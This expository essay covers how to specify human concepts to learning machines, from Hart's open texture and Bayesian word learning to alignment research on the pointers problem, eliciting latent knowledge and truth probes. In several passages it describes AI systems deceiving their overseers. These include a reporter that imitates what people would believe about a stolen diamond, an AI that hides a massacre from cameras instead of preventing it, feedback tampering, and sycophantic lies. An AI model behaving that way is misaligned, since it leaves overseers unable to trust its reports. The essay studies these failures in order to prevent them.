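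Open boundaries matter to anyone writing rules, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in 1958 with the example of a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, where somebody has to decide whether the word applies.

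Knowing which vehicles are typical doesn't settle the doubtful cases. In Rosch and Mervis's ranking of vehicles by typicality, wheelchairs came 12th and skates 18th. A park that wants to protect pedestrians might ban skates and admit wheelchairs, but any typicality cut-off that banned skates would also ban wheelchairs. Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that even in clear cases, whether a rule applies depends on its purpose. If veterans want to mount a working military lorry on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the lorry is certainly a vehicle, but the rule probably wasn't meant to keep it out.

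Hart later borrowed the term *open texture* from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. It means that unforeseen cases can leave a word's application unsettled, however carefully people have defined it. A council that banned vehicles in 1958 had no view on delivery drones. The intended concept is supposed to handle new cases by what the council's members would have said once somebody had explained drones to them, but two members who agreed about every vehicle of their day might have given different answers.

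### Exact clusters and leaky definitions

A concept may be real even when a loophole shows that its definition is poor. Suppose we measure the height and leaf width of a million dandelions and plot them as points. If the points form a bell-shaped cloud, five numbers describe its distribution exactly. Two give the centre (the mean), and three give how widely and in which directions it spreads (the covariance). But no box drawn on the plot will enclose every possible dandelion, because the bell curve never reaches zero.

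A definition made of conditions is a box of this kind. Suppose it has 20 conditions, each met by 95% of the concept's members, and that meeting one condition has no bearing on meeting another. The share of members that meet all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So the definition excludes almost two-thirds of the things it was supposed to cover, although each condition looked reasonable. To admit 95% of members, each condition would have to hold for about 99.7% of them. Both figures assume that the conditions are independent. If the same unusual 5% of members failed every condition, the definition would still admit the other 95%.

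Requiring most of the conditions works much better than requiring all of them. A rule that requires any 17 of the 20 admits about 98% of members. If outsiders meet each condition half the time, the rule admits only about one outsider in 780. Concepts work in roughly this way according to prototype theory, which grew out of Rosch's research and holds that a thing belongs to a category if it has enough of the relevant properties.

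The mean and covariance describe the cloud, but they don't determine where to stop calling things dandelions. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If pulling up a wanted seedling is nine times as bad as leaving a weed, the machine should pull a plant only when it is more than 90% sure the plant is a weed. A gardener who weighs these mistakes differently would want a different threshold for the same cloud.

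Someone also has to choose which features to measure. Most people, including children, say that a dog altered by surgery to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Clustering by appearance would group it with the raccoons, while clustering that included its ancestry or its insides would group it with the dogs.

### Three Dalmatians

With examples, the gardener doesn't have to put the concept into words, but any set of examples fits many concepts. Suppose a child hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all spotted things, Max himself, or the front half of a dog. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains how a learner can choose sensibly among such candidates.

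Their learner starts with a list of candidate categories and a prior probability P(*h*) for each candidate *h*. After seeing a set of examples *X*, it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *X*) ∝ P(*X* | *h*) P(*h*).

If the *n* examples are random members of a category with *s* members, the chance of drawing exactly those examples is

P(*X* | *h*) = (1/*s*)ⁿ,

or zero if any example falls outside the category. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Smaller categories make the examples they contain more probable, and this advantage grows quickly with the number of examples.

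Suppose 10 of 100 dogs are Dalmatians, and a learner initially thinks a new word is 20 times as likely to name dogs as to name Dalmatians. One Dalmatian as an example favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 10 to 1, so the learner would still prefer "dog" by 2 to 1. Three Dalmatians favour "Dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1, so the learner would then prefer it by 50 to 1. The word could still mean "dog", but then it would be an unlikely coincidence that every example was a Dalmatian.

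People show the same shift. Xu and Tenenbaum taught 22 adults and 36 children aged three and four made-up words such as *fep*. They used animals, vegetables and vehicles as examples, then asked which other objects each word applied to. The table gives the percentage of objects participants accepted. The wide examples might be a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig.

| Learners and examples | Same narrow kind (e.g. Dalmatians) | Same ordinary kind (e.g. other dogs) | Same broad kind (e.g. other animals) |
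|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96 | 76 | 9 |
| Adults, three narrow examples | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Adults, three wide examples | 94 | 91 | 87 |
| Children, one example | 96 | 40 | 17 |
| Children, three narrow examples | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Children, three wide examples | 94 | 88 | 62 |

In this experiment with children, the researchers named a single object three times, so that the children heard the word as often as those who saw three objects. The repetition did not narrow the word's meaning in the same way. The children seem to have counted objects rather than repetitions of the word, as the size principle requires, because naming the same object again provides no new sample.

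Learners also take account of who chose the examples. In a related experiment, a teacher either picked three similar objects to name or named one and asked the learner to find two more. Learners who picked the extra objects themselves gave the word a broader meaning, even though the examples were essentially the same. This was sensible, because the examples were similar by the learners' own choice.

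A machine that wrongly assumes its examples were chosen at random can become very confident in the wrong concept. Suppose the garden has 100 weeds, including all 10 plants on the gravel path. The gardener takes three photographs of plants on the path because the grass is wet, and correctly labels them as weeds. If the machine assumes she chose the plants at random, the size principle leads it to favour "plant on gravel" over "weed" by 1,000 to 1.

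Other kinds of information can help. A photograph of a weed in a lawn rules out "plant on gravel" as the meaning of "weed." A child who thinks *fep* might mean all dogs can rule that out after learning that a Labrador isn't a fep, or that feps are a kind of dog.

### Why the list of candidates matters

Three examples can be enough to learn a word only because the learner starts with a short list of possible meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner that gives every possible set of objects the same prior. The best hypothesis is always the set containing only the examples, so the learner has no reason to apply the word to anything new. After seeing three Dalmatians called feps, it would think a fourth Dalmatian and a lorry equally likely to be feps, because for every set that includes the fourth Dalmatian, there is another of the same size that includes the lorry instead.

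The teacher's concept also has to be on the machine's list. If its prior probability is zero, no number of examples can make it more probable. Suppose the list contains only botanical groups, and the gardener's weeds belong to several families. As she adds examples, the machine has to move to wider groups, until the narrowest one that fits may be "flowering plants", which includes her lettuces.

Xu and Tenenbaum built their model's list of categories from people's own judgments. The adults rated how similar the pictures were, and a clustering program turned the ratings into a tree of categories. The model predicted people's answers well, which is good evidence for how people choose from the list but much weaker evidence for where the list comes from. Xu and Tenenbaum left that question open.

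The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that two concepts can fit all the same examples and still differ on new cases. A thing is *grue* if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But someone who generalizes from these emeralds using *green* expects those dug up after the date to be green, while someone using *grue* expects them to be blue.

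Examining more emeralds before the date won't help, because every green one fits both predictions. Nor can we choose *green* for being simpler and not mentioning a date, because that depends on which words we start with. Somebody who grew up with *grue* and its partner *bleen*, which swaps the two colours, would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them *green* is the word that needs a date. Goodman concluded that we prefer *green* because people have used it in successful predictions for a long time, which he called entrenchment.

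The structure of the world gives a better reason to prefer *green* to *grue*. An instrument can detect green by measuring reflected light alone, but to detect grue it would also need the date and a record of whether anyone had examined the stone before the cutoff date. Neither affects how emeralds form. This counts strongly against *grue* for any learner whose senses and theories deal with light and minerals, but it doesn't prove that every possible learner must start from those.

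In practice, a wrong concept can be less strange than *grue*. "Plant on gravel" is a natural category, and so are many of the wrong concepts behind reasoning shortcuts.

### Learning the labeller's mistakes

The examples so far have had correct labels. Random labeling mistakes are fairly harmless because they tend to cancel out, but mistakes that follow a pattern are much worse because a good learner can find the pattern.

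Suppose the wildflower seedlings that the gardener mistakes for weeds account for 200 wrong labels among 10,000. A learner that expects 2% of labels to be random slips compares two hypotheses. If the concept is "weed" as she intends it, each of those 200 labels is a slip, with probability 0.02. If it is "weed, or a seedling of that wildflower", each is correct, with probability 0.98. Each mistaken label therefore favours the wrong concept by 49 to 1, or about 5.6 bits, and all 200 together favour it by about 1,120 bits.

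A preference for simple concepts won't lead the learner to the intended one, because adding "or a seedling of that wildflower" might take a few dozen bits, far less than the 1,120 it gains. If the 200 mistakes were scattered at random, the learner would have to list them one by one to fit them all. That would take about 1,400 bits, more than it would gain, so it would rightly treat them as slips. A learner that had to fit every label exactly would learn even the random mistakes.

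More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. If the human judge labels 100,000 examples with the same habit, the evidence for the wrong concept grows to about 11,000 bits, and the machine in effect learns a model of the judge.

Children make systematic mistakes before they use words as adults do. Ferreira (2019) collected 236 reported cases of overextension, in which a child applies a word too widely. Adults can correct those mistakes, but not mistakes they make themselves. If everyone in a town calls koalas bears, a child who does the same has correctly learned how the word is used there.

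### What children's word learning shows

The Bayesian account supports the first half of Wentworth's argument about babies, that they must already have some notion of what a word might name. In *Beyond Fast Mapping*, Carey (2011) likewise thinks that children's guesses must be highly constrained, given that they learn more than 6,000 words by age six.

The evidence that the world supplies candidate categories is strongest for objects. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch proposed that the perceived world is already structured, and that good category systems use that structure to give as much information as possible for little effort. Feathers and wings go together, for example, so a category that joins them saves effort. Infants seem to learn such groupings before they have words for them. In *Lexical Acquisition Through Category Matching*, 12-month-olds who had learned two new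 categories by looking at their members could extend a name to unfamiliar members after seeing it applied to one.

An infant in that position has seen one labelled example and many unlabelled ones, but Wentworth's estimate counts only the labelled kind. This helps his case, because it suggests infants can build part of the list from regularities they have seen. But seeing the objects isn't always enough. Two-year-olds who saw six objects from a new category failed to learn it when nobody named any of them, according to Northwestern University's *Infants can use a few labeled examples to spark the acquisition of object categories*. Those who heard only the first two named learned it as well as those who heard all six named.

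Children also seem to learn some of the constraints from language. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, adults extended a word from one example to other things of the same ordinary kind 76% of the time, compared with 40% for children. The researchers suggest that adults' stronger preference may come from long experience with how people use words. Children also tend to assume that a new word names a whole object and not its colour or texture. Aslin and Wang (2021) discuss the possibility that this is because words for properties are less common than words for objects. Samuelson and McMurray (2017) describe a wider move away from explanations based on inborn, language-specific constraints and towards general learning from richly structured experience, and much of that structure comes from the people talking to the child.

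Children learn words at an uneven pace. Between 12 and 18 months, they often need to hear a word many times to learn it, and some words seem to disappear. They also say *throw* and *run* well before *think* and *know*. Snedeker and Gleitman (2004) report that children don't use words for mental states as such until at least two and a half, and don't fully distinguish them until about four.

This delay might mean that younger children lack the concepts, or only that they lack evidence about what the words mean. When someone says "think", there is usually nothing to point at. Gleitman and Trueswell (2018), in *Easy Words*, argue that children learn their first words by matching them to what they see, then use those words to work out sentence structure, which helps them learn harder words. A child who hears "Mum thinks that the dog is outside" can tell from the grammar that *think* takes a whole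 claim.

Some concepts may not be among the meanings a child can consider for a word. Carey argues that learning certain words requires new basic concepts, which children can't build from the ones they have. For example, young children don't clearly separate weight from density, so they couldn't learn which of the two a word meant by seeing someone point at heavy things. They first have to develop a theory of matter in which the two differ.

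Wentworth's argument therefore works best for words like *dog* and *cup*, where infants can find much of the list by looking. It is weaker for words like *think*, and probably for *kind* and *fair*, which also depend on what goes on inside people. Even for *dog*, something particular to human brains could explain part of the agreement. If people have an inborn tendency to group things by shape, for example, a machine without it might group the same animals by the texture of their fur.

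## Specifying concepts of things that cannot be observed directly

A gardener can tell whether a plant is a dandelion by looking at it. She can't directly observe much of what she cares about, such as whether her sister overseas is happy, or whether a friend who disappeared ten years ago is still alive. When she labels cases like these for a machine, her labels record what she concluded from the evidence, which may differ from the facts she cares about.

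### Preferences about latent variables

Wentworth set out this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He represents a person as an ideal decision-maker whose model of the world consists mostly of latent variables. Let *L* be the latent variables she cares about, such as other people's happiness, and let *u(L)* be the value she places on them. She chooses the action *a* with the highest

E[*u(L)* | *a*],

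where E is the average according to her own model.

A machine built to help her has its own model, with different latent variables. It can't apply *u* to those, because *u* takes *L* as its input and *L* is defined only in her model. Someone first has to work out which things in the world, or in the machine's model, correspond to *L*, and what would make that correspondence correct. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because a person's latent variables feel to her like pointers to real things.

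The input to *u* can't be the complete physical state of the world, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. It also can't be the person's own estimate of that state. The gardener wants her sister to be happy, and a forged letter could convince her that her sister is happy without giving her what she wants.

A machine could fail to find the right input in three ways.

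- *L* may match nothing in the machine's model. Someone can care about the happiness of ghosts, but *ghost* probably refers to nothing in the world.
- The person may never compute *L*. She can want strangers to be happy without ever thinking about them or knowing that they exist.
- The data may not determine *L*. A forced smile can look exactly like a real one, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

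A person can act on a value she never computes. Suppose *u* is the total happiness of a million people, and her decision affects only one of them, her neighbour. She can choose correctly without working out the other 999,999 terms, because they stay the same whatever she does. However many such choices we observe, they give no evidence of how much she values the other people, because somebody indifferent to them would choose the same way.

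Asking her directly can go badly wrong too. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention, but the pictures don't show it. She ranks that world the same as an otherwise identical world at peace. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she objects to news reports of mass graves rather than to genocide.

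Suppose the AI can either prevent a massacre or keep reporters away from it. Both plans lead to the same pictures, so both get the same ranking, and an AI that is also built to save money will choose the cheaper one. More pictures would help only if they showed the places that matter to her, and the AI hasn't yet learned which places those are.

She could rank the AI's possible actions instead of their results. She would then have to predict what each action leads to, using a model of the world that is accurate enough and can represent the action. A medieval farmer asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering could not represent the plan in his model of the world.

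Some latent variables are easier to specify than *ghost*. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a radically different model of the world could recognise the pattern behind *tree*, because examining one tree gives information about others. Natural latents make this idea precise. In the best case, a concept such as *tree* is a natural latent, and the machine's model should contain a counterpart of it. For other concepts, the machine can either adopt the person's model, along with her mistakes about the world, or keep its own, in which her latent variable *L* may not mean anything. Both options are poor.

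### Ghosts and depression

The easy answer to the ghost example is that nobody has to make ghosts happy if there are none. Abram Demski has described a harder version, in which a person's whole morality depends on her ancestors' ghosts. She is honest, works hard, and refrains from murdering her relatives because she believes that this pleases the ghosts. If she learned that they didn't exist, she would eventually find something else to live by, but she doesn't trust in advance that it would be good.

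An AI that could predict her reaction perfectly would still not know how to help her, because she would want time, and probably some philosophical help, to work out how she ought to react. This is a problem for defining an intended concept partly by how a person would judge new cases once informed about them, because here the information damages the judgment that the definition relies on.

In the discussion of Demski's version, one participant doubted that many people are like this, because most of a person's motives don't involve ghosts and she would go on protecting her family after the news. Another noted that someone who burns incense for ghosts may also like incense, or want to do what the neighbours do, and an AI could still serve those wishes. Both replies are sensible for ordinary beliefs in ghosts, but they help less with a concept that a person's other values depend on.

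Demski's other, more realistic example is depression. People talk about it as if it were a hidden cause of someone's low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single cause. An AI that modelled all the links between these problems might treat patients better than any doctor, yet have no variable for depression. It would be a mistake for the AI to aim to convince people that their depression had gone, or to fall back on the cruder human model and lose the benefit of its own.

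Wentworth's approach is to look for a translation between the two models. Demski prefers to ask whether people have reason to believe the AI's estimates track what they care about. For example, a patient can trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgment of her depression over her own, without sharing or even understanding his theory. The AI's estimate has to match the truth as she conceives of it. If the AI were trained to match her own estimate, it could succeed by fooling her. Demski's approach works well when people can check an expert's record, as patients can to some extent with treatments. It is less useful when nobody can tell a good expert from a convincing one.

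### Related problems

Demski separates several problems that people tend to run together under the name of the pointers problem.

- Amplified values: nobody can inspect a whole world, so someone has to say what it would mean to evaluate a person's values better than she can herself.
- Compressed pointers: an AI needs the goal of serving human values before anyone can give it a full description of them.
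- Identifiability: many combinations of values, beliefs and errors fit the same behaviour.
- Ontology mismatch: the AI's model may lack the things that people's values are about.
- Wireheading and manipulation: an AI could tamper with its own feedback, or change what people want to something easier to provide.

Wentworth's essay is mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about the problem of amplified values. But identifiability can be a problem even if the person and the AI share every concept. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showed that preferring simple explanations does not solve it. Suppose the gardener pulls up a dandelion. She may value a clear lawn and be good at getting what she wants, or she may value dandelions and always do the exact opposite of what she wants. The action that maximises *u* also minimises −*u*, so the two explanations differ by little more than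 a minus sign and are almost equally simple.

People rarely make this mistake about one another, because they assume that others are roughly competent. An AI needs a similar assumption, which it cannot infer from behaviour alone.

### The guarded diamond

Even if the machine's model contains what the person wants to know, getting a truthful report of it is a separate problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, introduced this problem with a story about a vault.

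An AI guards a diamond in a building whose sensors, locks and other equipment are too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video looks best.

Some of those actions could let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. In the predicted video, the diamond would still appear to be safe. But to predict everything the camera will show, including the screen tearing a week later, the predictor must somehow have taken the theft into account. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI to report information like this that it has but the people asking lack.

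An obvious method is to add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

At least two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the list of actions would say.

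| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can label the cases in the first two rows correctly, and the reporters agree on those cases. The reporters disagree in the third row, where people would give the wrong label. Any of these wrong labels in the training data would favour the human simulator.

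Better data makes it harder for a human simulator to fit the training labels, but does not rule one out. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what she had done. A reporter that imitated the people watching would give wrong answers about some of her tricks. But if people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, a reporter could imitate an observer who checks for all hundred. It would pass this training and still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

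AI assistants could teach people that physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict well may take much less computing power than producing an explanation people can follow, so the predictor could still use physics that people don't understand. They also considered having people adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model might contain no variable for *diamond*, in which case people could use it to label only the video.

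### A proof about behaviour

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized part of this argument as theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model. Under suitable conditions, if an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems like it should produce honesty.

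The difficulty arises when the AI faces new situations. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and gets every training example right, but would miss some very subtle faults elsewhere. An AI that predicts whether the code is correct and an AI that predicts what the engineer would say both get a perfect score in training. If the training method doesn't favor one over another when AIs perform equally well, it may produce either. And if the engineer's mistakes in the training data follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally will predict the engineer's labels.

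The paper's title overstates the theorem, which shows that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest AI. Such training could still produce one most of the time, and real training methods favour some networks over others. The theorem also assumes that the AI and the people have the same variables and that a question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer, because the AI's model may contain nothing that the question is about.

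### Penalties for complexity and computation

If both reporters fit the training data equally well, people could try adding a penalty for complexity. This should favour the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning.

The penalty may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small. But the size of the human simulator depends only on how complicated people are, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that describing human reasoning takes a million bits and that the dictionary is 1% of the size of the predictor. With a predictor of 10 million bits, the dictionary takes 100,000 bits, and the penalty favours the direct translator. With a predictor of a billion bits, the dictionary takes 10 million bits, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

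Collin Burns, who led an early attempt to find truth inside language models, has a good argument that the direct translator must have a short description. The human simulator would wrongly answer many of the questions that no human can answer yet, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A fairly short list of correct answers to such questions should therefore be enough to single out the direct translator.

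The forum essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* accepts that such a description may exist but doubts that it helps. Something with a short description can still take a huge amount of work to compute, just as a problem stated in one line can take centuries to solve. The direct translator might still be enormous as a neural network, and training favours what is easy for a network. Nobody has the list of answers, either.

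Penalizing computation is more promising. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the video, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. This advantage could persist as the predictor grows. However, if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the direct translator might have to read a great many of them to answer a single question, and the human simulator can save time by reasoning only as carefully as the training questions require. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough for the direct translator to need less computation than the human simulator, and they found this approach more hopeful than the ideas they had considered before it.

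They also considered penalizing the reporter for waiting. The predictor must work out that a thief has taken the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show afterwards, so a reporter that reads only the early steps should have to rely on the theft itself. But suppose the thief first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and decides later whether to steal it. Fixing the camera determines that people will believe the diamond is safe before the thief's decision determines whether it is. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is would be faster than an honest reporter, but it would sometimes be wrong.

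These counterexamples show that a penalty could fail, which matters because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case. The counterexamples don't show how often a penalty would fail with an ordinary network. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, or at least have a clear idea of why the problem is hard. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still treat the problem as open and offer no solution.

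### Being a tree and looking like a tree

The essay on human abstractions distinguishes being a tree from being something people would call a tree. People have some procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a language model that predicts people will learn that procedure. This doesn't necessarily make the concept of a tree easier to specify, because the procedure can give the wrong answer. For example, if somebody cut down a tree and put up a papier-mâché copy, people would go on calling it a tree.

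The intended concept instead covers whatever people would call a tree after they had studied enough biology and examined the object closely enough. That process might take forever or never settle on an answer. The intended concept is also less useful for predicting what a person says when she glances out of the window, because that depends on how the object looks to her.

Asking the model for what is *really* a tree therefore doesn't solve the problem, even if the model understands the request. The essay compares this to giving someone a computer that simulates every molecule in a forest. He may understand that you want to know about real trees, but he still has to find them among the molecules.

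One reader replied that future models will act in the world and get feedback from people, which should force them to connect human words to real objects. The answer was that the person giving the feedback can still mistake papier-mâché for wood.

The optimistic view seems stronger for trees than the essay suggests. A model that predicts the world, and not only people's remarks, will predict better if it distinguishes a tree from a papier-mâché copy, because a tree grows and drops its leaves, while the copy falls apart in the rain. The person will eventually notice the difference too, so some of the feedback will favour the right concept. The essay's author allows for this possibility and places much of their remaining hope in it, but expects the concepts of more capable models to differ more from ours. The essay's argument is more worrying for a concept like happiness, because people may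 never find out that a smile was forced.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human answers cause the problem, one solution is to do without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's representation of truth using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both through a language model, record its internal state for each, and subtract the average state for texts ending in the same word, so that the word itself is no longer an easy clue. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to assign a probability of truth to each text. If *p*⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and *p*⁻ the probability for "No", the probe minimises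 the average of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving every text a probability of one half. It does this without using the right answer, because probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 get a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 get only 0.01.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out a sixth model that had already been trained on most of the questions. The probe only sorts questions into two groups, so Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which group meant "yes".

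They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, a promising sign that a probe could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the method has no particular connection with truth, because truth shares the structure it looks for with every other yes-or-no property of a question. If *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for questions that lack it, then the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the penalty is zero.

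That proof doesn't show which property a probe will learn, so the researchers tested this with a language model, Chinchilla. They asked it whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect which word had been added, some of them perfectly.

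In a more realistic test, each review came with a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes' outputs matched her opinion. In another test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the probes learned to predict her opinion on the questions where it differed from the truth. These probes were human simulators on a small scale, although they were trained without human labels.

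The prompts were artificial, and for a model trained to follow instructions, the results were as clear only when Alice was much more emphatic. But ordinary text is full of people's opinions, and a model might represent a typical reader's opinion as prominently as the truth.

### Whether truth probes carry over to new statements

Most later researchers have gone back to using labels. They train a probe on statements that people know to be true or false, then test it on statements of another kind. If the probe has found something like truth in general, it should work on the new statements too.

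Early truth probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" often failed on negated statements such as "Paris is not in Spain". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's explanation that models represent truth in two dimensions rather than one. In a simplified version, a model stores a number *t*, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a number *s*, which equals *t* for affirmative statements and −*t* for negated ones. Because *s* and *t* are always equal on affirmative statements, a probe trained only on those could learn either one. If it relies on *s*, it will get every negated statement wrong.

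More capable models seem to have this problem less. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carried over to negated statements on six topics.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Truth probes have more trouble with new tasks than with statements that add "not". In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes generally failed on tasks they had not trained on. Probes did better on each other's tasks when they pointed in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59. The three models in that study were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that probes carried over between similar tasks but not between very different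 ones. They went further and suggested that models have several notions of truthfulness.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, even within one subject, probes became much less reliable when judging a statement took a few more steps of reasoning. This is a problem for eliciting latent knowledge, which depends on a reporter trained on easy questions being able to answer hard ones.

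*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and another set of lies that the paper calls expectation-inverted. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies and tested on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.28. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5, and this probe usually ranked the false statement higher.

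A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them. The model therefore contains some general representation of truth, but training on one kind of statement may not find it. Sycophancy was closer to the other kinds in models that had not yet been trained to be chatbots, so chatbot training seems to have moved it further from them.

These failures have the same cause as the confusion of *s* and *t*. A probe can learn anything that always accompanies truth in its training data, such as the answer a model was instructed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can't distinguish this answer from the truth when the two always match in training, and that tests on similar data won't reveal the confusion. After the researchers added labelled examples from contexts where the two differ, a new probe recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the main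 case. The new probe also had more training data than the old one, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the added variety alone.

A probe may also track which answer the model has committed to. For *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's first answers and kept it fixed as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. If a user talks a model out of a correct answer, such a probe may be no more reliable about the truth than the model's next reply.

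All these tests use statements that people already know to be true or false. A probe that passed all of them might have learned to detect what well-informed people believe, because those beliefs match the truth in every test. To separate the two, researchers would need cases where well-informed people are wrong and the model is right, and they can't label those cases until somebody discovers the mistake.

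False beliefs from the past can partly test whether a probe tracks truth or human opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models playing people from earlier times, using false statements that people of the period believed and others that they would have rejected. A probe that separated these two groups pointed in an almost entirely different direction from the truth probe, so the models did not represent "people believed this then" in the same way as "this is true". This is some evidence against the crudest kind of human simulator. But people today know that the old beliefs were false, so a probe that had learned modern opinion would also pass this test. The researchers also caution that their truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

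## What experiments show about the concepts of trained systems

The natural abstraction hypothesis also applies to concepts other than truth. If it is right, networks trained on different data should sort dogs, flowers and colours in similar ways, and people should recognise the categories. Researchers have tested this by comparing networks with one another and with people. They have also looked for systems that predict or play a game extremely well without having the concept a person would use.

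### Comparing a picture network with a text network

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dandelion and the sentence "a dandelion on a lawn" are like two shadows of the same scene. If the hypothesis is right, a network that learned enough from photographs should end up with much the same model as one that learned enough from text.

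To test this, they compared vision networks with language models that had learned only from text. The internal numbers can't be matched directly, because one network may use 1,000 of them per item and another 4,000, in no common order. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and listed the ten most similar pictures and the ten most similar captions for each pair. The score for pair *i* is the share of the two lists that coincides,

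|N_image(*i*) ∩ N_text(*i*)| / 10,

and the overall score is the average over all pairs. If two of the ten pictures nearest to the dandelion photograph also have captions among the ten nearest to its caption, that pair scores 0.2.

Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks also had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another in many ways.

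The highest score between language and vision networks was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the agreement is above chance. The score is still far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a major difference between the networks.

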